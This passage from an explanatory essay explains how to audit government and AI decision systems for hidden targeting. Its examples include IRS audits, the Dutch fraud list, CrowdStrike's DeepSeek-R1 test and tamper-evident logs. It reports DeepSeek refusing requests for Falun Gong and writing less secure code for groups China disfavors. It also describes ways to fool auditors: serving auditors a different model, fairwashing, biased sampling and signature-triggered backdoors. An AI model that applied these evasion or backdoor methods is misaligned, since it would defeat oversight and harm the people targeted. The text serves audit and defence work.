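The main IRS program for these audits looked for overclaimed credits, and simulating audit selection with that goal produces a disparity close to the real one. When the simulated goal is to find all underpaid tax, the disparity reverses. Mistakes about which children a taxpayer may claim were more common on Black claimants' returns (about 27% against 16%), while the people who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black. Looking for overclaimed credits was also cheap, since auditing a return with substantial business income cost about $370, against $23 for other EITC returns.

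The choice of goal did not explain the whole disparity. Elzayn and colleagues also suspect that the IRS's data predict errors less well for some groups. For example, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the agency's inspector general (TIGTA), fathers' Social Security numbers were missing more often for Black and Hispanic claimants, which made it harder to confirm that their children qualified.

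Because the selection was largely automated and race was not an input, Elzayn and colleagues are confident that the IRS did not treat identical returns differently by race. Nothing in their study suggests that anyone chose the goal to burden Black taxpayers. But a hostile operator could choose a goal for that reason and produce the same audit rates. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator would need to know what the people who set the goal knew and wanted at the time.

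The IRS acknowledged the disparity in May 2023. Its main division for these audits cut the number it opened from 183,607 in fiscal year 2023 to 86,521 in fiscal year 2024. The agency also largely replaced the old scoring model and planned two trials of machine-learning models. According to the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), the IRS also stopped taking a fixed number of cases from some streams of returns regardless of how the mix of filers changed over the season, and began picking the most productive cases as they came in.

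It is harder to say whether any of this worked. In May 2025 TIGTA found that the IRS had no results yet and no measurable goals for reducing the disparity, though the agency agreed to start annual monitoring. By then the Trump administration had closed the Treasury Equity Hub, a team that studied such gaps, and the closure likely stalled the work, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Effort to End Racial Bias Threatened by Trump DEI Mandate* (2025). The Taxpayer Advocate Service, a watchdog inside the IRS, has also dropped a plan to analyze its own cases by demographic group, according to its *Determine Whether TAS Case Receipts and Outcomes Are Consistent*. Fewer audits mean fewer Black taxpayers are audited, but the ratio could be the same as before.

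### When nobody records the trait

Elzayn and colleagues could estimate race from names and neighborhoods, which predict it well in the US, and check the estimates against voters' own answers. Political opinion is much harder to estimate. Agencies seldom record it, and the US Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as speech and protest, with exceptions that include authorized law enforcement. The rule makes it harder for an agency to build a blacklist and for an auditor to find out whether one is in use. Staff may occasionally write down a person's politics themselves, as in some disputed field notes at FEMA, the US disaster agency.

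Usually the auditor needs a proxy, a recorded trait that stands in for the missing one. Party registration, campaign donations and local election results are all possible proxies, but each mislabels some people. In the earlier example, the operator raises the rate of document requests from 5% to 8%. If only half the people labeled as disfavored are targets, the rate in the labeled group is 6.5%. The gap is half as large, so the auditor needs about 1,420 people instead of 380. If only a quarter are targets, the auditor needs about 5,460.

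More data can make up for mislabeling of this kind, but not for a proxy that itself affects the burden. If the auditor uses neighborhood to guess at party, and the office has a lawful reason to check one neighborhood more, the comparison is confounded again because the extra checks can look like targeting by party.

Software can't detect political opinions any more than an auditor can, so an operator who wants to burden critics has to give it something it can detect, such as a list of names, a keyword or a membership. An auditor who finds out what the operator used no longer has to guess who the targets were.

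### The Dutch fraud list

From November 2013 to February 2020, the Dutch tax authority kept a list of suspected fraudsters in an application called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening, or FSV. In its 2021 report, *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)*, the country's data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, counted about half a million entries on at least 244,273 people. Some had committed fraud, while others were listed because of an anonymous tip, a message from the police or a town council, or the output of an algorithm that looked for suspicious returns. Apart from those algorithms, FSV was simple software, a database with a large free-text box. Staff entered nationalities, medical details and criminal records. In some cases they labeled a person a fraudster without a proper investigation, and when an investigation cleared someone,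 they often left the suspicion on the list.

Being listed could lead to closer checks and financial harm. Most people didn't know they were on the list, even when the tax authority sent them questions because of it. The government later looked into refusals that seemed unremarkable. According to a letter to parliament in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications, the government compared people on the list with people the benefits office had labeled as acting with "intent or gross negligence", and with records of voluntary debt settlements. A family in debt could lose its chance of an affordable payment plan because of that label. Each refusal came with a lawful-sounding reason, so the person refused had little reason to suspect the list.

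The problems with FSV came to light through internal privacy reviews and journalism, not through an analysis of audit rates. An internal privacy check found problems in April 2018, and a fuller assessment in November 2019 concluded that FSV broke data protection law and had to be shut down. The tax authority kept it running until February 27, 2020, after journalists had begun asking the finance ministry about it early that month. The newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL published the internal assessment within days of the shutdown.

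The regulator found that FSV had no legal basis and no clear purpose, that it held false and outdated information, and that too many employees could open it. The tax authority had tried to restrict access in May 2019 by changing the internal link to the application. It kept no log of who viewed, changed or exported the entries. In April 2022 the regulator imposed a fine of €3.7 million for six violations, which are listed in the European Data Protection Board's notice *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022). According to a government letter in Officiële bekendmakingen, the regulator described years of carelessness, negligence and a "discriminatory" way of working. These findings don't establish that officials set out to punish people they disliked, and most entries probably began as sincere suspicions.

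Finding a list like this makes the comparison much easier. The consultancy PwC studied the effects of FSV for the government, starting with 9,084 people whom the benefits office had entered in it between 2014 and 2019 (Officiële bekendmakingen describes the scope). If the base rate is 5%, an auditor with that many names has an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5.6%.

Confounding is still a problem, because a list of suspected fraudsters will include some real ones, who deserve extra checks. The most informative cases are people who stayed on the list after an investigation cleared them. If the office kept checking them more than similar people who were never listed, the list itself is the likely reason.

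However, averages don't show whether any one person was affected. Another letter in Officiële bekendmakingen explains that the Dutch government decided to pay compensation only where a listing had an actual effect. The tax authority's own research helps determine who qualifies. Without a log of who looked at an entry before refusing a request, it can be very hard to prove that the listing affected a particular person.

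### Timing

Sometimes the best comparison for a person is the same person a week earlier. If an operator reacts quickly to something people do, the penalties those people receive will cluster just after it. An auditor can look for that cluster without a perfectly matched comparison group, because most confounding traits, such as income or an untidy file, don't change in a few days.

Suppose 1% of the members of a program for trusted travelers lose their membership each year, and an agency identifies 10,000 members at protests. The number who would lose it within three days by chance is

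10,000 × 0.01 × 3/365 ≈ 0.8

Three losses would be mildly suspicious, since luck alone produces three or more about 5% of the time. Ten would be very strong evidence, since luck would produce ten or more about once in 50 million tries if losses are independent. The short window helps because very few losses would normally occur in it. By the formula for attributing burdens to targeting, roughly nine of the ten losses would be due to something other than the usual turnover.

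A single loss is much weaker evidence. A member picked in advance has about a one in 12,000 chance of losing membership in a given three days. But among 10,000 protesters, there is a better than even chance that at least one will lose membership by chance, and that person is the one who will call a lawyer. This matters for cases such as the lawsuit over Global Entry, a real American program of this kind.

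A cluster can also have innocent causes. Police may have arrested some of the protesters, and an arrest may be a lawful ground for removal, so the auditor can set aside the people who were arrested. Or the agency may process all its removals on one day each month, and that day happened to follow the protest. To check for this, the auditor can count removals over the same three days among members who weren't at a protest. The auditor can also count the protesters' own removals in the three days *before* the agency identified them, which should again give about 0.8. The auditor has to fix the length of the window beforehand, since trying several lengths is another form of repeated testing.

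An operator can defeat the test by spreading the removals out. If the ten extra removals happen at random times over a year, the auditor can't distinguish them from normal variation, because the 100 that would happen anyway typically vary by about ten in either direction. The auditor also needs to know when the agency identified each person, and usually only the agency's own records include that date.

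## Can the AI be caught by giving it matched cases?

An investigator who can run the office's software can easily invent comparable people instead of finding them in its records. In a matched-case test, the investigator gives the system two cases that differ only in the trait suspected of triggering worse treatment. Suppose the benefits office's software requests an extra document more often when a file mentions the small-business party than when an otherwise identical file doesn't. Self-employment can't explain the difference, because both files describe the same self-employed person.

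The idea comes from paired testing, which civil rights groups and researchers have long used to catch landlords and employers who discriminate. A Black tester and a white tester with similar incomes ask about the same apartment, or an employer receives two equivalent résumés under different names. The pairs are never perfectly matched, since testers may differ in manner as well as race. A landlord who gets too many similar inquiries may also become suspicious.

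These problems mostly disappear with software, and *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that algorithms can therefore make discrimination easier to prove. People who discriminate may lie about it, or may not know why they decided as they did. In one experiment the paper describes, bystanders were less likely to help a stranger when other people were around, but insisted that the others had made no difference. An investigator can test an algorithm by rerunning it with one feature of an applicant changed, although reading its code doesn't reveal what it will do. The investigator can also examine the training data and the goal that the designers set. This is possible only if somebody has kept the data and the system, so Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require it. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become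 even harder to detect than it is now.

Repetition also solves the problem of small numbers. To detect a rise from 5% to 6%, an auditor needs about 6,400 runs with the suspicious trait and 6,400 without it. Many disfavored groups have fewer members than that, but a computer can easily do that many runs. If the software gives the same answer every time, one run of each file is enough, though the auditor has to choose the files well. For example, if an operator has lowered the threshold for one group from 80 to 60, only files that score between 60 and 80 will be treated differently.

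If the software checks names against a list, it will treat an invented party member normally, so the auditor has to start with the file of a real person who suspects she is on the list, and swap her name and ID number for others. If her file would normally draw a request 5% of the time and the operator has raised this to 8%, about 830 runs with her details and 830 with substitutes give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Unlike a disparity audit, this test can work for a single person on a short list. The auditor should try many substitute names, because a language model's answers can shift a little with any change in wording.

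### The DeepSeek experiment

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published a matched-case test of DeepSeek-R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model was writing computer code, not making decisions for a public body. But insecure code is deniable in the same way as a small penalty. Every model writes some, so nobody can tell from one flawed program how the model treats the customer.

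CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test that used 50 coding tasks, such as working with databases or encryption. Before each task, CrowdStrike told the model whom the code was for, using one of 121 wordings. One was "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and another added nothing. The company sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts, and had a second language model grade the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A human graded 85 of the answers as a check, and the second model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

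When nothing was added to the prompt, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%. The model also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. In some of these cases, it wrote a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning before replying that it couldn't help.

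In a less formal follow-up, CrowdStrike asked for a complete website for a Uyghur group. The site worked, but it never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Every time CrowdStrike repeated the request, the resulting site had severe flaws, while similar requests for a football fan club produced sites with much milder flaws.

### How strong the evidence is

The Tibet result is weaker than it looks. Fifty tasks with five runs each make 250 answers per wording. If the 19% also rests on 250 answers, the difference has a z-score of about 2.2. That would be significant if CrowdStrike had tested only one wording, but it tested 121, and a Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to about 3.5 for a two-sided test. If the wordings had no effect, about two of them would still look this bad by chance.

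The comparison also changes two things, because the plain prompt mentions neither Tibet nor control systems. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes a September 2025 Washington Post report that includes a closer match. When the prompt asked for industrial control system code and named no place or group, 22.8% of the answers had flaws. So nearly half of the increase may have come from mentioning the control system rather than Tibet.

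| Comparison, assuming 250 answers on each side | Share of answers with flaws | z-score (line: about 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No added words, against a control system in Tibet | 19% and 27.2% | 2.2 |
| A control system, against one in Tibet | 22.8% and 27.2% | 1.1 |
| A control system, against one run by the Islamic State | 22.8% and 42.1% | 4.6 |

The Islamic State result does pass the threshold. The model refused 61% of that group's requests, so the 42.1% may rest on only about 100 answers, but the z-score would still be about 3.6. The refusals to Falun Gong hardly need a statistical test. According to the Post, the Islamic State was the only other group or region DeepSeek refused, so the base rate was close to zero and 45% is far more than chance could produce. As with the red codes in Zhengzhou, the conspicuous burden is easier to establish than the deniable one.

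CrowdStrike may have better evidence than the example it published. Its list of wordings fits a grid that pairs 12 settings, such as a bank or a hospital, with nine regions or groups, counting "none" as one of each. The list also includes 13 named organizations. Pooling the settings would give about 3,000 answers for Tibet and 3,000 with no region. A rise from 19% to 22% would then have a z-score of about 2.9, above the threshold of about 2.7 for testing eight regions and groups. Every wording used the same 50 tasks, and some tasks are harder than others, so comparing the answers task by task could make the test more sensitive. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code, but it gives no pooled rates and doesn't explain how it allowed for testing so many wordings.

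Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that the company picked out its most striking results, and assumes that the rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong and the rest of the Tibet prompts were lower. The suspicion seems fair, and a full table of results would settle it.

The AI judge's mistakes can also distort the results. A judge that makes the same mistakes under every wording will usually make a real difference look smaller. But the word "Tibet" in a code comment might change the judge's mistakes and create the appearance of a difference where none exists. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested how presentation affects AI code reviewers and found that LLaMA 4 flagged 91% of vulnerable C and C++ samples under neutral wording, but 54% under one kind of positive wording. Its false alarms fell almost as much, so the wording mainly changed how readily it flagged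 code overall. An auditor can reduce this risk by removing identifying words from the answers before giving them to the judge.

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong, describes repeating the experiment with two of the trigger wordings and a neutral one, on 20 tasks five times each, and finding no noticeable difference. But with 100 answers per wording, the chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% is about 40%. The AI judge also rated about 85% of the neutral answers as vulnerable, so it was probably applying a much stricter standard than CrowdStrike's. A second test, which used 282 samples from an existing security benchmark and fixed rules instead of an AI judge, also found no difference. The post warns that CrowdStrike left out many details and that the team repeating the experiment had no security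 background. These results make the Tibet effect somewhat less likely but don't rule it out.

Even a solid effect would not establish a motive. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, told Politico that the research showed the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool to undermine American security. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply may have taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that this affected its code. Experts quoted by the Post said the cause could also be deliberate sabotage, or training data that contained worse code from places like Tibet. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek,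 research suggests*, DeepSeek had not replied to the Post's request for comment.

An auditor of a benefits office would face the same ambiguity. If the software treats party members worse in a matched test, the operator may have arranged it, or the model may have learned a bias in training that nobody at the office knows about. A sentence about party members in the prompt would suggest that the operator arranged it. If the effect persists when the auditor runs the model without the office's prompt and lists, it probably comes from training, and the auditor would then need to find out who trained the model and on what data.

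### The tested system and the real one

CrowdStrike ran the raw, downloadable version of DeepSeek-R1 so that filters in DeepSeek's app or online service couldn't affect the answers. This was sensible for studying the model, but users of the app might get different results. In an agency, the difference between how the model behaves in a test and how applicants are treated could be much larger. An operator can give the auditor a fair model while doing the targeting with a list, a queue or a manual override. The auditor therefore has to test the whole process, from the application to the letter the applicant receives.

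Models also change, so an audit can go out of date even if the agency does nothing. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models from five providers to decide on investments in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini repeated this matched-case test three times over 13 months, with 248,400 calls in all. A year later, the same model under the same name had a significantly different pattern of bias. When providers retired a model, its successor had the same bias, but its size and form differed. Providers gave between zero and six months' notice of such changes. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the model changes and a record of the version behind every response.

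Because the provider may update the system, a matched-case test that finds no unequal treatment in March is weak evidence about a decision made in October. An operator accused over the October decision can also blame an update, and that explanation may be true.

### When the operator recognizes the auditor

Regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) points out that a platform can then use one model for the auditor and another for everybody else. An auditor can try to catch this by comparing the platform's answers with prior knowledge about the task, such as a set of cases with known correct answers. But the paper proves that this fails if the platform knows what the auditor will compare against, because it can choose answers that look both fair and plausible, so the auditor has to keep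 the reference cases secret.

Something like this has reportedly happened already. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation of Meta's public ad library, which regulators in Japan were searching for scams. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the regulators' search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads it found so that the regulators would find fewer.

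Very little cheating is needed to pass. Godinot and colleagues show that if an auditor tolerates a gap of ε between two groups and the true gap is *d*, the operator has to change at least

(*d* − ε) × (size of the smaller group in the audit)

answers. In an audit of 400 cases, half from each group, an operator can hide one percentage point of excess disparity by changing two answers. Suppose the auditor secretly knows the true answers to five of the 400 cases, and the operator has a one in five chance of recognizing each of these check cases and leaving it alone. The probability of catching the operator is then only about 2%.

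Their remedy is to hide the audit inside a larger set of cases. It works as follows:

1. The auditor and the operator agree on a large set of cases, perhaps several times the number that the auditor wants to use.
2. The operator runs all of them and locks in the answers, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor picks a random subset and retrieves those answers by a cryptographic method called private information retrieval, which hides from the operator which ones the auditor has read.

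An operator who wants to cheat now has to change answers across the whole set. In a simulation with data on American criminal defendants, hiding half of the racial gap took 156 changed answers instead of 39. With 50 check cases, the chance of detection rose from 68% to 90%. In many of the other simulations, the chance of detection roughly doubled.

The method is much less useful when the disfavored group is small and the gap is slight. In a dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of the cases and the gap was under one percentage point, 50 check cases caught the manipulation less than 3% of the time, even with the audit hidden. An operator who imposes small penalties on a small group is in roughly this position. The operator also knows the larger set, and so can still prepare fair answers for every case in it.

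Real decisions may make the best check cases. A person who got a document request last month has the letter to prove it, and the auditor can mix that person's file in with the others. If the system under test approves many files that the office held up, then it probably isn't the system that made the decisions, or somebody overrode it. One mismatch is not enough evidence with a language model, because its answers vary. The auditor could also get real answers by submitting secret applications, but a false benefits claim may be a crime, and this won't work where the system checks identities against a national register.

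An operator may instead manipulate the evidence. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists several ways to do this. In fairwashing, the operator gives a fair-looking explanation for unfair decisions. It might publish a simple rule based on income and missing paperwork that reproduces most of the system's results without mentioning party. In stealthily biased sampling, the operator releases a selection of real cases that only looks representative. Suppose the benefits office sent requests to 160 of the 2,000 party members. It could release 1,000 of their files, including only 50 with requests, chosen so that the members' ages and incomes look typical. Every file would be genuine, and the rate would be a normal 5%. To prevent this, the auditor has to draw the sample at random from a list known to be complete.

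The same paper also considers auditors who collude with the operator. When several auditors pool their results, one who secretly works for the operator can report false answers that make the system look fairer on average. Agency leaders who choose their own auditor would find it even easier to get a false result.

### Triggers that no test can find

In the cases discussed so far, the auditor could guess which trait to vary. The auditor may not be able to do that if the model has a backdoor, which is a hidden mechanism that makes it behave differently when its input contains a trigger. The trigger can be something nobody would think to test.

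Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds a backdoor triggered by a digital signature, a code that anyone with the public key can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A valid signature, hidden in tiny changes to the application such as the last digits of the loan amount, switches the model's decision. Without the secret key, no feasible amount of computation will find even one application on which this model and an honest one disagree. They also proved that, for certain simple types of model, a backdoor can remain undetectable to someone who has the complete model and its training data, under some standard cryptographic assumptions.

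The paper's example is about approving loans, but the method could also be used for penalties. A clerk who knows the key could add a few cents to a target's declared income, and the software would flag the file as suspicious. Invented test cases would almost never contain this trigger, but the target's file would. Because the trigger is a signature that depends on the rest of the file, almost any small edit would remove the flag. If an auditor separately changed the target's name, street number, and a cent of declared income, and the flag vanished each time, the auditor would have good reason to suspect a backdoor.

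Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss adding a little random noise to each input before the model processes it, a defense that doesn't require finding the trigger. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that still works.

A backdoor that enters through the training data is easier to uncover. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, for instance by supplying slanted past decisions. If the model can learn the trigger from those examples, an investigator can learn it too by running the same training procedure on the same number of labeled examples. If the trigger is too complex to learn, the attack doesn't work. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor of this kind that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.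 But the investigator needs full access to the model and enough examples of inputs with and without the trigger. In a benefits office, getting those examples would require already knowing who many of the targets were.

Most operators probably won't bother with any of this. A backdoor takes expertise, and the signature version also needs someone to alter each target's file. A list of names or a sentence in a prompt is much simpler and may never face a serious audit.

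### Checking which model answered

A more ordinary worry is that the operator shows the auditor one model and uses another on the public. Researchers have studied a commercial version, in which a company sells access to an expensive model but secretly answers some requests with a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) evaluates several ways to detect the swap, including statistical comparisons of the answers, benchmark scores and the probabilities the model assigns to its words. It tests these methods against providers who swap models at random or who recognize benchmark questions and answer those with the expensive model.

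A provider that swaps models for only a fraction of requests is harder to catch than one that swaps them for all, and an operator might treat a disfavored group the same way. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for partial swaps using only the text of the answers. Honest providers also adjust their models, for example by changing how randomly the model picks words, but this tends to shift all the answers together. A partial swap instead leaves individual answers that look strange for the advertised model. In tests on real services and constructed mixtures, *API-TAIL* could detect low rates of substitution with few queries while limiting false alarms.

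An operator can add a hostile sentence to the prompt without swapping the model. *API-TAIL* treats an undisclosed default prompt as a legitimate setting for a provider to choose, so it isn't designed to flag one. The auditor would have to know the approved prompt as well as the approved model, and check that the answers fit both.

Cai and colleagues suggest that secure hardware could eventually give stronger assurance. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that can certify what software it is running. If an agency had to run its model and prompt inside one, an auditor could check that they were the same ones that had passed the test. This would reduce performance somewhat, and the agency would have to agree to it or be legally required to do it. The certificate would also cover only what runs inside the protected hardware, so a clerk could still hold back the files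 of people on a list before the model received them.

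## Can records be made that the operators cannot quietly alter?

An auditor who wants to know which prompt or list an office used last October usually has to ask the office. Suppose the benefits office added a sentence about party members to its prompt in September and removed it in November. An auditor who arrives in December won't find the sentence in the prompt, or in the change history if the operator has edited it. A tamper-evident log is designed to let outsiders detect later changes or deletions, though it can't prevent them. The methods for building one are much older than modern AI, and *NovaFabric* (2026), a proposal for recording what AI agents do, traces them to work by Haber and Stornetta on proving when a document existed.

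### Fingerprints, chains and trees

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string called a hash or fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same fingerprint. If the function is secure, nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same fingerprint.

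Suppose the benefits office logs four decisions, A, B, C and D. The simplest protection is a hash chain. Write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data end to end:

h₁ = H(A)
h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ B)
h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ C)
h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ D)

Each fingerprint depends on every entry so far. If the operator changes B a month later, h₂, h₃ and h₄ all change, and anyone who wrote down the old h₄ can tell that the log is different. But a computer can rebuild a chain of a million entries in seconds, so if nobody outside the office has a copy of h₄, the operator can change B, recalculate the fingerprints, and present a chain with no visible flaw.

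A chain is also awkward to check. To prove to one applicant that her decision is entry A, the office would have to give her all the later entries so that she could recalculate the chain, and those are about other people. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the fingerprints in pairs:

a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C), d = H(D)
ab = H(a ‖ b), cd = H(c ‖ d)
root = H(ab ‖ cd)

The office publishes only the root, one short string that depends on all four entries.

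### Checking the log without reading it

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. Suppose the applicant's decision is C. The office gives her C and two fingerprints, d and ab. She calculates c = H(C), then cd = H(c ‖ d), then H(ab ‖ cd), and compares the result with the published root. If they match, the log contains C exactly as she has it. The proof does not show her anyone else's entry in readable form.

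Doubling the size of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20. Crosby and Wallach designed efficient structures for such logs in 2009. *Right to History* (2026), another proposal for AI agents, reports that their proof for a log of 80 million events took only 3 kilobytes.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries to the log. Suppose the log held A, B and C on Monday, when its root was H(ab ‖ c), and the operator added D on Tuesday. An auditor who kept Monday's root asks for the fingerprints ab, c and d. The auditor recalculates Monday's root from ab and c, and Tuesday's root, H(ab ‖ H(c ‖ d)), from all three. If both match, the first three entries are the same on both days. If the operator had changed B overnight, ab would be different, and no set of fingerprints would produce both roots.

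A root protects the log entries it covers only after it has been sent outside the office. An operator who publishes one root a day can still rewrite, undetected, anything logged since the last one.

Fingerprints can leak personal data when the input is easy to guess. If an entry consists of a name and the words "party member", anyone can hash that phrase and look for a match. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the data before hashing. The published fingerprint is then called a commitment, because it fixes the content of the data before the owner reveals them. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, uses commitments in place of sensitive details so that the log doesn't become a second store of personal data. But because the log holds only commitments in place of those details, an operator can delete the originals, perhaps citing privacy law, and nobody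 can recover them from the fingerprints.

### Why a log needs witnesses

An operator could also keep two logs, showing the applicant one in which B is a request for a missing payslip and the auditor another in which B is an approval. Each log has its own root, and all the proofs work because each log is consistent with itself. The applicant and the auditor could expose this split view by comparing roots, but they may never be in contact.

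The designers of Certificate Transparency knew about this problem. Certificate Transparency, whose latest specification is called RFC 9162, is a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Its designers wanted users' software to exchange roots and look for differences, but they left the method for later, as *NovaFabric* points out. Syta and colleagues supplied one with a group of witnesses. A witness is an independent party that keeps copies of a log's fingerprints, so that the operator cannot rewrite it unseen. In practice it would work roughly like this:

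1. The office sends each new root to all the witnesses, with a proof that it extends the previous one.
2. Each witness checks the proof against the last root it signed. If they fit, it signs the new root.
3. Applicants, auditors and courts accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

If a root needs signatures from *t* of *n* witnesses, an operator with two conflicting logs has to get at least 2*t* − *n* witnesses to sign both. With five witnesses, three would have to cheat if four signatures are required, but only one if three are required. Requiring more signatures makes cheating harder but also makes the log easier to block. If four of the five must sign, two witnesses can stop the log by refusing.

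Witnesses see only fingerprints, so even a political opponent of the agency could serve as one without learning anything about applicants. But the operator must not be able to appoint, fire or frighten them. In Zhengzhou, a court, a university and a newspaper in the same city might all have failed that requirement.

### Proposals for AI systems

Several proposals from 2026 apply these methods to AI, mostly for companies whose AI agents take actions such as sending messages or making purchases. In *Mandato*, each record contains the time, the requested action, the version of the rules that applied, the outcome, and how the software evaluated each rule. The records form a hash chain, and an outside service regularly timestamps a Merkle root. In the most formal version, EU law would presume that the timestamped roots are intact. *Mandato* says that an auditor could then check that the log is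 complete without trusting the operator. This seems too strong, because a timestamp proves that a root existed at a certain time but not that it was the only one, so an operator could get two logs timestamped and later choose which one to show.

*NovaFabric* has witnesses sign its roots for this reason. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) puts its fingerprints on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers. It criticizes AWS CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service for its cloud computers, because the integrity check relies on trusting Amazon, which is inadequate if Amazon is a party to the dispute. A benefits office that runs its own log would have the same problem. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) focuses on when the software confirms that it has safely stored a record, so that a crash can't erase a decision it has already acknowledged. Its design has no witnesses,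 and the paper describes it as local evidence rather than a public system. An agency could use it to catch a dishonest clerk, but it would give outsiders little protection against the agency's leaders.

### What the log has to hold

A log of only final decisions would miss most of the steps at which an operator can target people. The table lists what an administrative AI log needs to record and what each kind of entry could expose.

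| What the log records | Abuse it could expose |
|---|---|
| The whole input, including anything the software looked up | A match against a hidden list of names |
| The whole prompt, including standing instructions | A hostile sentence about a group |
| The model's version and settings | A different model for some people |
| Every output, including those nobody used | Running a file again until the answer is bad |
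| Every override, with the person, time, old and new result, and stated reason | A clerk who reverses approvals for certain people |
| Every change to a list, a threshold or training data | A lower threshold for one group |
| The time each file enters and leaves each queue | Files that keep sinking |
| Every change to accounts, permissions or the logging itself | Users whose activity leaves no record |

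Records need to include unused outputs, which are easy to overlook. Suppose a language model's output calls for an extra document 5% of the time, partly at random. An operator who runs each target's file twice and keeps the answer that is worse for the target raises the rate to 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%. Because the prompt and model are the approved ones and every answer in the file is genuine, only a record of the discarded runs would reveal what the operator did.

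A full log would also supply the prompt and settings for matched-case tests of past decisions, if the office keeps a copy of the model too.

### What no log can prove

No log can prove that its entries are true. If a clerk writes "payslip illegible" about a clear payslip, the log will preserve the false entry and prove only that nobody has changed it. A classic design by Schneier and Kelsey protects only the entries that a computer made before an attacker took it over, and *Agent Flight Recorder* accepts the same limit. Neither design prevents false entries by an operator who has run the computer from the first day.

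A log also can't prove that nothing happened off the record. A supervisor can tell a clerk over lunch to delay a file. Signed receipts can help with part of this problem. If every applicant gets one on the day she applies and another with each decision, she can ask for an inclusion proof, and the office should have to explain itself if it can't produce one. A receipt would also show when a delay began. But receipts don't help people who never learn that anything happened, as was the case for most people on the Dutch fraud list.

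The log also can't establish why someone made a change. It might record that an employee lowered the threshold for one district from 80 to 60 on September 3 because of "increased fraud risk". The entry proves that the change happened, and it gives an investigator a name, a date and a stated reason to check against the evidence available at the time. If the district had held a protest on September 2, the timing would be some evidence of retaliation, but the employee could still be telling the truth.

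### Missing accounts at the labor board

In a dispute at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces American labor law in private workplaces, some activity allegedly left no record, and some records no longer exist. In April 2025 Daniel Berulis, an IT employee at the Board, told Congress that DOGE staff had arrived in March and got into its systems. Michigan Public's *5 takeaways about NPR's reporting on the whistleblower report about DOGE* sets out the allegations. Colleagues had told Berulis that DOGE demanded accounts with almost unlimited power to read, copy and alter data. When an IT employee proposed setting up the accounts so that the Board could track their activity, someone told the IT staff to stay out of DOGE's way. Berulis also reported that somebody had manually turned off monitoring systems and that an unusually large amount of data had left the network.

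This case is not about AI, and Berulis said he did not know why DOGE wanted the data. But the Board's case system holds lists of union activists, which would be useful to anyone drawing up a private list of people to penalize.

The Board denied the allegations. Its spokesman said that it had not given DOGE access, that DOGE had not asked for any, and that an internal investigation had found no breach, according to MPR News' *A whistleblower's disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025).

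The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, then examined DOGE's access in *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026). The report covers April 16 to July 25, 2025, when two DOGE staff were formally on loan to the Board. GAO left out the earlier weeks to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the Board's inspector general, so its findings neither support nor refute what Berulis said about March. Board officials told GAO that DOGE first contacted them on April 15, which is hard to reconcile with his account.

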